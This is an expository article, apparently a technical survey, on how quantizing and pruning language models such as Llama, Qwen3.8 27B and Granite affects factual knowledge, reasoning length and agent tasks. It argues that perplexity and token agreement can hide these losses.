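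That rise doesn't show that the compressed model gave more answers that were both true and informative. Multiplying the percentages gives the right share only if truth and informativeness are unrelated, but evasive answers tend to be true and uninformative. For the smallest GPT-3, the same multiplication gives 27%, almost twice the measured 14.2%. Based on Fu and colleagues' percentages, the real share could be as high as 27% for the baseline and as low as 4% for the one-list version. The further training may also have made the model less evasive, which rounding alone might not have done.

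Llama 2 13B behaved more as expected. Quantizing it to 4 bits with either AWQ or GPTQ lowered its share of truthful answers from 67.8% to about 64.5%, and its share of informative answers by 2 to 5 points.

Fu and colleagues also asked the models to judge simple statements as true or false, including negated ones such as "The capital of the United States is not New York". On these, the two-list version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 93.2% to 49.4%, about the level of guessing, while its share of truthful TruthfulQA answers fell by only 4 points. (The paper's text attributes the drop to the one-list version, but its table shows that version at 92.0%.)

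## Knowledge lost at similar perplexity in small and pruned models

Two quantized models can have similar rises in perplexity even though one has lost far more knowledge. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) tested whether small models could still define rare words after quantization. At about 2 bits, WikiText-2 perplexity rose by 44.7% in Qwen2.5-7B and by 47.6% in Granite-4.0-H-1B, a small IBM model, but Qwen lost only 3.6% of its correct definitions while Granite lost 43.6%. Pruning, which removes weights instead of rounding them, can also make a model lose more knowledge than its perplexity suggests.

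### The word test

Singh and colleagues tested 27 quantized models from 13 families, with 0.35 to 14 billion weights. All were publicly available GGUF files from Ollama or Unsloth. The lowest precision was usually Q2_K, which Singh and colleagues put at about 2.6 bits per weight, though whole files take more (3.16 bits for Llama 3.1 8B).

The test used 429 rare English words, such as "recondite", "pusillanimous" and "dirge". Singh and colleagues generated the list with a language model and checked it against dictionaries and a word-frequency database. The median word occurs about once in 4.6 million words of text.

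For every word, each model had to write three sentences on a given topic that included the word, and then define the word in one sentence. The first task counted as a success if the word appeared. A program accepted a definition if it contained one of about seven synonyms or phrases, in any grammatical form. It rejected many correct definitions that used other words, so its scores averaged 10 points below those of an AI judge that graded all 98,409 definitions. But their measurements of how much each model lost differed by only 2.5 points on average. A human reviewer agreed with the judge on 62 of 65 definitions.

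Using a word is easier than defining it, because the prompt supplies the word. At 16 bits, Granite-4.0-H-1B correctly defined a dirge as a mournful song. At 2 bits, it answered that the word might be a misspelling of "dire". It still included "dirge" every time the prompt required it, though one sentence was about taking a dirge through Europe. Over all 429 words, its success at including the required word fell by only 2.1%.

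The difficulty of writing definitions doesn't fully explain the loss. On a separate list of 100 common words, Granite lost 12.0% of its definitions, a loss that was not statistically significant. Among the rare words it could define at 16 bits, it lost 57% of the rarest third and 37% of the least rare third.

At Q2_K, three models broke down completely. The models with fewer than 2 billion weights lost 20 to 67% of their definitions. Most of the larger ones lost less than 15%, but Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion weights, lost 43%.

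### Matching perplexity, different losses

Singh and colleagues also measured WikiText-2 perplexity for nine of the Q2_K files:

| Q2_K file | Rise in perplexity (%) | Change in correct definitions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-H-7B | 18.0 | +1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.9 | −20.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.7 | −3.6 |
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 47.6 | −43.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Unsloth | 93.7 | −43.6 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 137.9 | −49.0 |
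| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 145.3 | −66.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Ollama | 158.0 | −61.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 241,000 | −100.0 |

Qwen2.5-7B went from 385 correct definitions to 371, and Granite-4.0-H-1B went from 362 to 204. Granite's percentage loss was twelve times Qwen's, though that ratio is imprecise because Qwen's net loss of 14 words isn't statistically significant. Chance can't explain the gap between 14 words and 158. Unsloth's Llama 3.2 1B also went from 362 correct definitions to 204, though its perplexity rose about twice as much as Granite's.

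Even so, the rise in perplexity ranked the nine files in nearly the same order as the loss of definitions, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Singh and colleagues accept that perplexity tracks overall damage and consider it a way to catch broken files that takes little compute. In Qwen2.5-3B, for instance, it rose from 9.04 to 21,797. But they argue that users can't infer how many definitions a file has lost from its perplexity or from the rise in perplexity. They recommend testing each file on the ability the user needs.

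The two Llama files are versions of the same model and had the same perplexity, 15.14, at 16 bits. At 2 bits, the one whose perplexity rose more also lost more definitions, as we would expect from Jin and colleagues' results. The misleading pair consists of two different models, one with over seven times as many weights as the other. Their tokenizers also differ, so equal rises in per-token perplexity don't mean exactly equal damage.

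A comparison within the Qwen2.5 family avoids the tokenizer problem. The 3B model at 3 bits and the uncompressed 0.5B model have almost the same perplexity (15.38 and 15.29), but the 3B model defined 47.1% of the words and the 0.5B model defined 67.8%. In Jin and colleagues' tests of older Qwen models, a larger model at 3 bits beat a smaller uncompressed one on MMLU despite having higher perplexity. Rounding may harm knowledge of rare words more than the knowledge MMLU covers. The conversion of Qwen2.5-3B may also be unusually poor, since the model was unusable at 2 bits.

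### How an average dilutes rare facts

Rare facts account for few of the tokens in the average. Suppose compression makes 1% of tokens ten times less probable and leaves the rest alone. The average loss, meaning the average negative log-probability per token, then changes as follows:

rise in average loss = 0.01 × ln 10 = 0.023

new perplexity / old perplexity = exp(0.023) = 1.023

Perplexity alone can't distinguish a severe loss on a few tokens from a small loss on all of them. If compression made 1% of tokens ten times less probable and left the rest unchanged, a perplexity of 8.00 would rise by 2.3%, to 8.19. It would rise by the same amount if every token became about 2.3% less probable, which would change very few answers.

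The words in this test are much rarer than one token in a hundred. Singh and colleagues measured perplexity on 51,200 tokens. If all 429 words on their list were as common as the median one, together they would appear about five times in a text of that length. If those five tokens became 1,000 times less probable, perplexity would rise by only 0.07%. Perplexity also measures only how well the model predicts a word from its context, which is a different task from defining it.

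Nearly all of Granite's 47.6% rise must therefore come from other tokens. Dilution explains why perplexity doesn't reveal the lost definitions, but not why Granite lost so many and Qwen so few. Singh and colleagues suggest that larger models store rare words with more redundancy, so rounding destroys fewer of them. Across 23 models, those with more weights generally lost fewer definitions (a rank correlation of 0.72). Granite-4.0-H-7B also fits this idea. This mixture of experts lost no definitions overall, even though it uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion weights per token. But Singh and colleagues compared it with an 8-bit version instead of the 16-bit original, and they didn't examine how any of the models store words.

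### Pruned Vicuna models in 2023

Sparsity is the share of a model's weights that pruning sets to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its input activations and removes the weights with the lowest products. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the pruning error, much as GPTQ does for quantization error.

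In *Compressing LLMs*, Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023) argued that perplexity made these methods look better than they were. They found that the perplexity of Vicuna models with 7 to 33 billion weights did not change significantly up to roughly 45 to 60% sparsity. They then built LLM-KICK, a set of harder tests drawn from existing data: trivia questions, MMLU, questions with supporting documents, news summaries and MT-Bench. They counted a compressed model as adequate if it kept at least 95% of the original's score.

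These are some of their results for Vicuna-7B. The last column gives GPT-4's average grade for answers to the MT-Bench questions:

| Version of Vicuna-7B | Trivia (%) | MMLU (%) | Chat grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 65.4 | 47.1 | 7.76 |
| Magnitude, 30% sparsity | 60.8 | 42.2 | 7.20 |
| SparseGPT, 30% sparsity | 58.5 | 43.7 | 7.19 |
| Wanda, 30% sparsity | 61.2 | 45.5 | 7.20 |
| Magnitude, 50% sparsity | 14.0 | 5.0 | 3.31 |
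| SparseGPT, 50% sparsity | 42.9 | 30.8 | 6.21 |
| Wanda, 50% sparsity | 44.7 | 38.6 | 6.84 |

At 30% sparsity, magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT all missed the standard of keeping 95% of the original trivia score. At 50%, Wanda had lost 32% of that score and SparseGPT 35%. The exact sparsity at which a model fails is uncertain because random variation can be larger than the 3.3 points that the standard allows. With magnitude pruning, for example, the trivia score was 61.7% at 10% sparsity and 66.5% at 20%.

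Jaiswal and colleagues describe the drop on MMLU as milder and say this is because choosing an answer is easier than producing one. But at 50% sparsity, Wanda removed 38% of the model's margin above chance on MMLU and SparseGPT removed 74%, in both cases a larger share than on trivia.

The pruned models did better when the prompt contained documents with the answer. The 7B model then met the standard up to about 40% sparsity and the 13B model up to about 50%. Pruning had evidently damaged their stored facts more than their ability to find an answer in a text. Hardware can exploit pruning that zeroes a fixed number of weights in each small group, such as two in every four, but no method met the standard on any test under that restriction.

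Quantization generally did less harm than pruning. Rounding to 8 bits and removing half the weights both halve the amount of weight data, not counting the space needed to record where the zeros are. The 8-bit GPTQ version lost nothing on MMLU and scored 60.1% on trivia, compared with 44.7% for Wanda at 50% sparsity. GPTQ's five-point loss on trivia is surprisingly large for 8 bits, and random variation may account for part of it.

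Users also had little reason to prune a larger model instead of using a smaller one. When Jaiswal and colleagues pruned Vicuna-13B to the size of the 7B model, it scored 45.3% on MMLU with Wanda and 46.3% with SparseGPT, while the uncompressed 7B model scored 46.7%.

### Later results on Llama 3.1 8B

In a newer model, perplexity did show the damage from pruning. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, pruned the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B to 50% sparsity. Its WikiText-2 perplexity rose from 7.13 to 12.74 with Wanda (up 79%) and to 15.46 with SparseGPT (up 117%).

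Wu and colleagues also tested the model on PopQA, about 14,000 factual questions without answer options. They counted how many of its right answers became wrong, which leaves out flips in the other direction. ShortGPT, in the fourth row, removes whole layers:

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | WikiText-2 perplexity | Right answers lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 8.45 | 22.3 |
| AQLM, 4-bit | 8.45 | 56.5 |
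| Wanda, 30% sparsity | 9.29 | 22.6 |
| ShortGPT, 5% of layers removed | 9.89 | 35.0 |
| GPTQ, 3-bit | 10.04 | 53.0 |
| Wanda, 50% sparsity | 12.74 | 54.7 |

These are all versions of one model, so neither size nor tokenizer can explain the mismatches. GPTQ and AQLM at 4 bits have the same perplexity to three decimal places, but AQLM lost two and a half times as many right answers. The AQLM versions may be faulty, because the model lost more answers at 3 bits (73.1%) than at 2 (59.2%). ShortGPT and 3-bit GPTQ are a safer example. Their perplexities differ by 1.5%, but they lost 35% and 53% of the right answers. Conversely, 3-bit GPTQ and Wanda at 50% sparsity did similar harm to PopQA answers, although one raised perplexity by 41% and the other by 79%. Wu and colleagues measured perplexity on at most 8,192 tokens, so a longer text might change the perplexity figures somewhat.

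#### Rare and popular facts

Wu and colleagues found that the model usually lost a larger share of its right answers about popular subjects than about obscure ones, the opposite of the pattern with rare words. Singh and colleagues reply that PopQA measures popularity by Wikipedia page views instead of word frequency. They add that they found little damage to rare words in models of the size Wu and colleagues tested, 8 to 9 billion weights. Another possible reason is that some right answers about obscure subjects are lucky guesses, which don't depend on a stored fact. The pattern Wu and colleagues found was also weaker on a second set of questions.

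Other evidence suggests that compression makes models lose rare facts more easily. In *ACE-Compression*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 4-bit quantization with 50% pruning in six models. Most compressed versions kept more of their score on C-Eval, which covers school and university subjects, than on a test of little-known facts about particular people and characters. The gap was modest with quantization and wider with pruning.

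#### Knowledge compared with other abilities

von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, concluded that compression largely preserves factual knowledge but harms reasoning and instruction following. Their scores for Llama 3.1 8B only partly support this:

| Test | Uncompressed | GPTQ, 4-bit | Wanda, 50% sparsity | Margin above chance lost with Wanda (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.4 | 61.4 | 40.6 | 57 |
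| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 79.1 | 68.2 | 20 |
| GSM8K | 76.8 | 71.6 | 19.5 | 75 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 28.3 | 25.3 | 20.7 | 27 |

The conclusion holds for quantization, which lowered GSM8K and IFBench scores but left MMLU and HellaSwag unchanged. Pruning with Wanda hurt mathematics most, but MMLU lost a larger share of its margin above chance than instruction following did. Von Rad and colleagues divide each compressed score by the original score without subtracting the chance level. By that measure, Wanda preserved 84% of the model's knowledge. When Wanda removed two weights in every four, MMLU fell to 27.6%, barely above chance, but the knowledge measure was still 61%.

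The damage also depends on the model. Pruning Qwen2.5-7B to 50% sparsity with Wanda lowered its MMLU score from 71.8% to 67.0%, a loss of about 10% of its margin over chance. *FN-Prune* (2026) likewise reports that when whole experts are pruned, better perplexity than other compressed models doesn't guarantee good results on every task.

#### Higher instruction-following scores after pruning

Perplexity can get worse while instruction-following scores improve. Martra (2025), in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, removed 40% of the units inside the layers of Llama 3.2 1B that process each token separately. Perplexity and MMLU got worse, but the IFEval score rose from 10.4% to 15.2%. The 3B model's score rose from 9.4% to 13.1% after a 10% cut. Both were base models without chat training, so they followed few instructions even before pruning. Since IFEval doesn't check whether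 answers are correct, the higher scores don't show that the pruned models gave more useful answers.

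## Qwen3.8 27B in 2026

Qwen3.8 27B, which Alibaba released on 14 August 2026, writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, unlike most of the models in the earlier cases. It can also work as an agent, running commands or editing files and using the results to choose its next step. An early error can therefore affect a lot of later text. Even so, the model did about as well at 4 bits as at 16 in most tests. At around 3 bits its instruction-following score held up. Its results on long programming tasks at that size depended heavily on who had made the compressed file, and below 2 bits the model was useless.

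### From 16 bits to 1

In an August 2026 post for the company Quesma, *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, Migdał compared the 16-bit model with five GGUF files. The files came from Unsloth, which distributes quantized models. "UD" in a file's name stands for Unsloth Dynamic, a scheme that gives some layers more bits than others.

There were three tests. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, IFBench tests instruction following, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks that the model carries out on a computer's command line. These are the results at the model's default reasoning effort, the highest of three settings:

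| File | Size (GB) | Bits per weight, from size | GPQA Diamond | IFBench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (baseline) | 55 | 16 | – | – | – |
| Q8_0 | 29 | 8.4 | little difference | no change | not run |
| Q4_K_M | 17 | 4.9 | little difference | no change | matched baseline |
| UD-Q2_K_XL | 10.7 | 3.1 | slightly lower | no change | noticeably lower |
| UD-IQ1_S | 6.2 | 1.8 | below guessing | – | – |

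The baseline's scores on GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench matched the ones Alibaba had published. This is a useful check on the set-up, because faulty set-ups probably caused several of the odd results in earlier cases. Changing the reasoning effort affected the GPQA score far more than quantizing from 16 bits to 4 did.

Migdał drew 95% confidence intervals but did not give the number of runs. The intervals are wide on GPQA Diamond. *Qwen3.8 27B 3Bit GSQ* describes a separate single run in which the uncompressed model answered 178 questions correctly, or 89.9%. The 95% interval for that score is about 85% to 93%.

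### IFBench between the extremes

Like IFEval, IFBench uses programs to check whether an answer follows its instructions. The Allen Institute for AI chose less familiar instructions for IFBench, such as putting a given word at an exact place in a given sentence, because models had overfit to IFEval's 25 types.

Migdał was surprised that the IFBench score did not fall even with UD-Q2_K_XL, which reduces the model from 55GB to 11GB. The smaller file did noticeably worse than the original on Terminal-Bench, so testing only instruction following would have missed the loss. Llama 3.1 405B with AWQ showed the reverse pattern, in which its IFEval score apparently collapsed while its knowledge scores held.

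One possible reason is that IFBench prompts contain everything the model needs to pass, so it doesn't have to recall any facts. A reasoning model can also check a draft against the instructions before it answers. The answers were fairly short, at around 4,000 tokens including the reasoning, compared with about 8,000 on GPQA Diamond. As with IFEval, a wrong or useless answer can pass, so the 2-bit file's answers could have been worse without lowering its score.

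IFBench, with about 300 prompts, may also be too small to show a moderate loss. If 20% of the outcomes flipped between two versions of the model, the change in score would have a standard error of 2.6 points, so a drop of up to about 5 points could be due to chance.

### How much a match can hide

Terminal-Bench has fewer than a third as many tasks, so the 4-bit file's match with the baseline is weaker evidence than it sounds. A test will detect a real loss about four times in five if the loss is 2.8 standard errors. With n tasks, a success rate p and a flip rate F, that gives:

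same tasks for both versions: detectable loss ≈ 2.8 × √(F / n)

separate tasks for each version: detectable loss ≈ 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

For a success rate of 70% and a flip rate of 20%, the results are:

| Tasks per version | Detectable loss, same tasks (points) | Detectable loss, separate tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 13 | 19 |
| 300 | 7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 6 |

A single run of Terminal-Bench could therefore easily fail to show a five-point loss at 4 bits. Repeated runs would reduce the error. The flip rate used here is a guess.

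Results from other makers of quantized files suggest that any loss at 4 bits is small, though they don't agree on its size. ByteShape's *ShapeLearn-Lite Held Up. ShapeLearn Did Better* (2026) gives combined benchmark scores for 32 files as percentages of the baseline score. Unsloth's Q4_K_M got 97.0%, less than two smaller Unsloth files, UD-IQ4_XS (99.2%) and UD-Q3_K_XL (97.6%). Either something is wrong with the Q4_K_M file or the scores are uncertain by a point or two. ByteShape tested a newer version of that file than Migdał did, because Unsloth had replaced its files on 19 August.

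Tests of single files disagree more. The 3-bit file in *Qwen3.8 27B 3Bit GSQ* beat its baseline on GPQA Diamond by three questions. *Qwen3.8-27B-Escha-W2* reports that a file with 2.5 bits per weight got one fewer question right than an 8-bit version. But *Qwen3.8 27B W4A16 AWQ GPTQ* reports that a 4-bit file lost 4.2 points on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and 8.3 on the 2025 one. The file's maker attributes the gap to quantization rather than chance. However, each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so if the two scores are independent, the larger loss is only about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference.

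None of these tests measures how many facts a model has forgotten. In *Quantization hurts knowledge nonlinearly*, Migdał found that compression had changed the benchmark scores of the previous model, Qwen3.6 27B, surprisingly little. He then used 1,400 factual questions to investigate why people still considered the smaller files worse in everyday use.

### The collapse at 1 bit

Both of the 1-bit files that Migdał tested scored around 25% on GPQA Diamond, the chance level for four options, and the smaller one scored below it. Scores could fall below chance because the files often ran out of tokens while reasoning and returned an empty answer, which counts as wrong.

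That is also why both files scored lower at the highest reasoning effort than at the lowest. Extra reasoning gives an intact model a chance to find a mistake, but a badly damaged model is more likely to add new ones or repeat itself, and the longer it goes on, the more often it hits the limit. The 6.2GB file cost $167 to test on GPQA Diamond and IFBench, compared with $80 for the 55GB original. Long, unfinished answers probably account for much of the difference, although the 4-bit file also cost more than the original, at $120.

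Nari Labs, a small company that makes its own compressed version of the model, also found that quality drops sharply at very low bit counts. Its method, NariQ, chooses how many bits to give each weight matrix by predicting the damage, which normally grows about fourfold for every bit removed. According to PyTorchKR's *Nari Labs, 에이전트 세션으로 보정한 3비트 이하 양자화 NariQ 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the technical report, the prediction failed at 1 bit. Raising 12 matrices from 1 bit to 2 added only 0.021 bits per weight to the model's average but cut its KL divergence from the baseline by 7.2%, much more than predicted. Nari Labs then set a minimum of 2 bits.

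### Whether quantized models reason for longer

UD-Q2_K_XL also generated more tokens than the baseline, though by a much smaller margin. On tasks that both solved, it took as many turns but generated about a quarter more tokens. This comparison excludes the tasks that the 2-bit file failed, where it was most likely to have repeated itself without making progress, so the overall increase may be larger.

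Generating extra tokens reduces the time saved by using a smaller file. ByteShape measured 107 tokens per second for UD-Q2_K_XL and 79 for Q4_K_M on the same card, a gain of 36%. If the 2-bit file needs 25% more tokens than the 4-bit one, it finishes only about 8% sooner.

An earlier paper, *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025), tested reasoning models based on Qwen and reported that quantization did not make their outputs longer. It also found W8A8 and W4A16 harmless, and lower precision risky. But *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3 models quantized to 2 bits often wrote much longer reasoning, with loops, late decisions and passages that never ended. The models generated each token faster, but the extra tokens could cancel the gain.

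*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, 2026) gives evidence that much of this extra text is unnecessary. Making 50 tokens associated with overthinking less probable shortened the reasoning by 12 to 23% without lowering accuracy. Doing the same to random tokens did not help. So some of the damage from quantization seems to be that the model keeps reasoning after it could have answered correctly.

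Qwen3.8 27B reasons too much at its default setting. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) asked a 4-bit version to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The drawing took 21 minutes, and the model used 22,276 tokens of reasoning to produce 3,223 tokens of output. Without the same request to the 16-bit model, we can't tell how much of the reasoning came from quantization.

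### Agent tasks with 150 tool calls

Above 2 bits, the largest losses are on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks. An agent averages about 150 tool calls (commands, searches and file edits) over about 50 minutes per task, with a median context of 92,000 tokens. In results that Unsloth published, one 3-bit file from ISTA-DASLab, an Austrian research group, solved 63% as many tasks as the baseline. On AIME, the same file scored 96.9%, against the baseline's 97.7%. Kim (2026) notes in *NariQ* that no existing file at 3 bits or below solved more than 72% as many DeepSWE tasks as the baseline.

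Very small error rates could produce a loss of this size. Suppose quantization adds a 0.3% chance, at each tool call, of a mistake from which the agent can't recover. Over 150 calls:

share of tasks still solved = 0.997^150 = 64%

A 0.3% error rate would barely change the score on a benchmark with one answer per question. Agents notice and fix some mistakes, for instance when a test fails, so the true error rate is probably higher.

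The amount of text alone doesn't explain the gap. In the *Qwen3.8 27B 3Bit GSQ* run, the uncompressed model used 603,000 tokens on AIME's 30 problems, or about 20,000 each. The 3-bit model used about as many and solved every problem. Unlike AIME, DeepSWE also requires the model to work from long tool outputs.

Kim blames the calibration text. Many methods calibrate on short pieces of web text and check the result with perplexity. NariQ uses recordings of the uncompressed model working as an agent and measures KL divergence only on tokens the model wrote. Tool outputs stay in the context, but errors in predicting them don't count, because an agent never has to write them and long outputs could otherwise dominate the average.

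The 3.0-bit and 2.5-bit NariQ files matched the baseline on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1 within the margin of error. The 2.0-bit file scored 7.3 points lower on DeepSWE, measured by the share of tests its programs passed, and 11.7 points lower on AIME. These are the maker's own results, and 113 tasks are too few to rule out a loss of several points. If the results are correct, a low number of bits doesn't necessarily make an agent fail, and the earlier files failed partly because of how their makers had compressed them. NariQ also uses a different number format from those files and distributes bits differently, so calibration may explain only part of the difference in results.

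### Providers serving the same model

Users can pay OpenRouter for access to a model instead of downloading it. According to its *Qwen3.8 27B* page, OpenRouter sends each request to one of several companies that host the model. In November 2026 it compared providers serving Qwen3.8 27B at 16, 8 and 4 bits and detected no difference in task success. However, OpenRouter gains if customers trust the cheaper providers, and a comparison with too few tasks can miss a real difference. Even 1,000 separate tasks at each precision could miss a loss of five points.

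Providers also differ in more than precision. *So you want to use OpenRouter?* (Moustafa, 2026) lists OpenRouter's own scores for companies hosting another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek got 90.2% on GPQA Diamond and 81.3% on a test of tool use, while DigitalOcean got 75.3% and 58.4% with the same published weights. Sail Research got 70.8% and 75.2%, so it scored far below DeepSeek only on the science questions in GPQA Diamond.

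Each company chooses its precision, its software and the program that reads the model's tool calls. A bug could therefore hide damage from 4-bit quantization if it lowers a 16-bit provider's score, or look like such damage if it lowers a 4-bit provider's score. Running all three precisions on the same software would separate the effects of quantization from those of bugs.

Differences in cost also may not show up in success rates. *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer* compared providers of GLM 5.2, another open model. Those serving it at 4 bits used 6% more tokens per problem, and some answers continued to the token limit. Customers paid for the extra tokens.

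### Comparing models token by token

Agent tests are expensive. Migdał spent about $2,300 on Terminal-Bench alone to test three versions of the model. Makers who publish dozens of compressed files therefore rely on measures that take much less computing, such as KL divergence and token agreement. KL divergence compares the next-token probabilities of the original and compressed models. Token agreement is the share of positions in a text at which both models rank the same token first. Both models read the same fixed text, so a disagreement at one position doesn't affect later ones.

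A high agreement rate can still mean very different answers. If two models agree on 97% of tokens and each position is independent, then:

chance that 32 tokens in a row match = 0.97^32 = 38%

The table applies this formula to published figures for Qwen3.8 27B from *Qwen3.8-27B EXL3 K5/K6* (2026), *Qwen3.8 27B INT4 AWQ GPTQ*, AtomicChat and Unsloth. The sources used different texts, so small differences between rows mean little.

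| File | Token agreement (%) | Chance of 32 matching tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EXL3 K5/K6 | 97.5 | 45 |
| INT4 AWQ+GPTQ | 96.3 | 30 |
| AtomicChat AD-IQ3_S | 92.4 | 8 |
| AtomicChat IQ1_M | 76.3 | 0.02 |
| Unsloth UD-IQ1_S | 72 | 0.003 |

Unsloth describes the last file, which scored below chance on GPQA Diamond, as keeping about 72% "top-1% accuracy". The word "accuracy" is misleading because the figure measures agreement with the baseline, not whether answers are right. Many tokens, such as the second half of a long word, are so easy to predict that even a badly damaged model gets them right.

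Agreement at one token position isn't independent of agreement at others. If two models agree on 99% of tokens for half of the prompts and 95% for the other half, the average is still 97%, but 46% of the outputs match over 32 tokens. The INT4 file's description also lists a figure of 48, which appears to be the median number of tokens before its output differs from the baseline's. If errors were independent, the median would be about 18.

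#### Unsloth's 32-token test

Unsloth accepts that agreement on one token is a poor guide to how a model behaves in use. It therefore generates 32 tokens with each quantized file for each of 300 prompts, always choosing the most probable token, and compares them with the 16-bit model's output. The prompts come from Terminal-Bench 2.1, DeepSWE, mathematics competitions and other sources, and Unsloth kept them out of its calibration text to guard against overfitting.

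The model generates freely in this test, so an early error can affect what follows, as in real use. But 32 tokens are only 0.4% of the roughly 8,000 that the model wrote for a GPQA question, so the test can't detect a loop that starts later in the output. KL divergence has a similar problem with short texts. In *Measuring Model Quantisation Quality with KL Divergence*, McLeod (2026) measured a divergence of about 0.0016 for an 8-bit version of Qwen3.6 27B on short prompts and 0.014 on longer ones.

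If the test were much longer, say 8,000 tokens, almost any compressed model would fail to match the baseline's text exactly, including models that solve every problem the baseline solves. Even two models that agree on 99.99% of tokens would write identical text of that length in only 45% of cases.

#### Different and worse

A different token is often just as good. The INT4 file picked a different token than the baseline at 22% of positions where the baseline's top two tokens were nearly tied, but at only 0.9% of positions where the baseline was confident. Lotfi found that KL divergence was highest where the baseline was least certain. At these positions, the choice may be between "so" and "therefore", or between two valid ways to start a proof.

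Unsloth's *Qwen3.8* guide recommends random sampling for the model's reasoning mode, so even two runs of the same uncompressed file soon diverge. A fairer test is whether the compressed model's answers succeed as often as the baseline's. Token agreement doesn't measure this, because one changed token can be a harmless synonym, a wrong sign in an equation or a marker that ends the answer early.

ByteShape ranked an early set of its own files by KL divergence and later found that they did better on benchmarks than the ranking suggested. ByteShape was judging its own product, but the result fits earlier findings for Qwen3.6 and Devstral by Nikolić and colleagues, who work at ByteShape.
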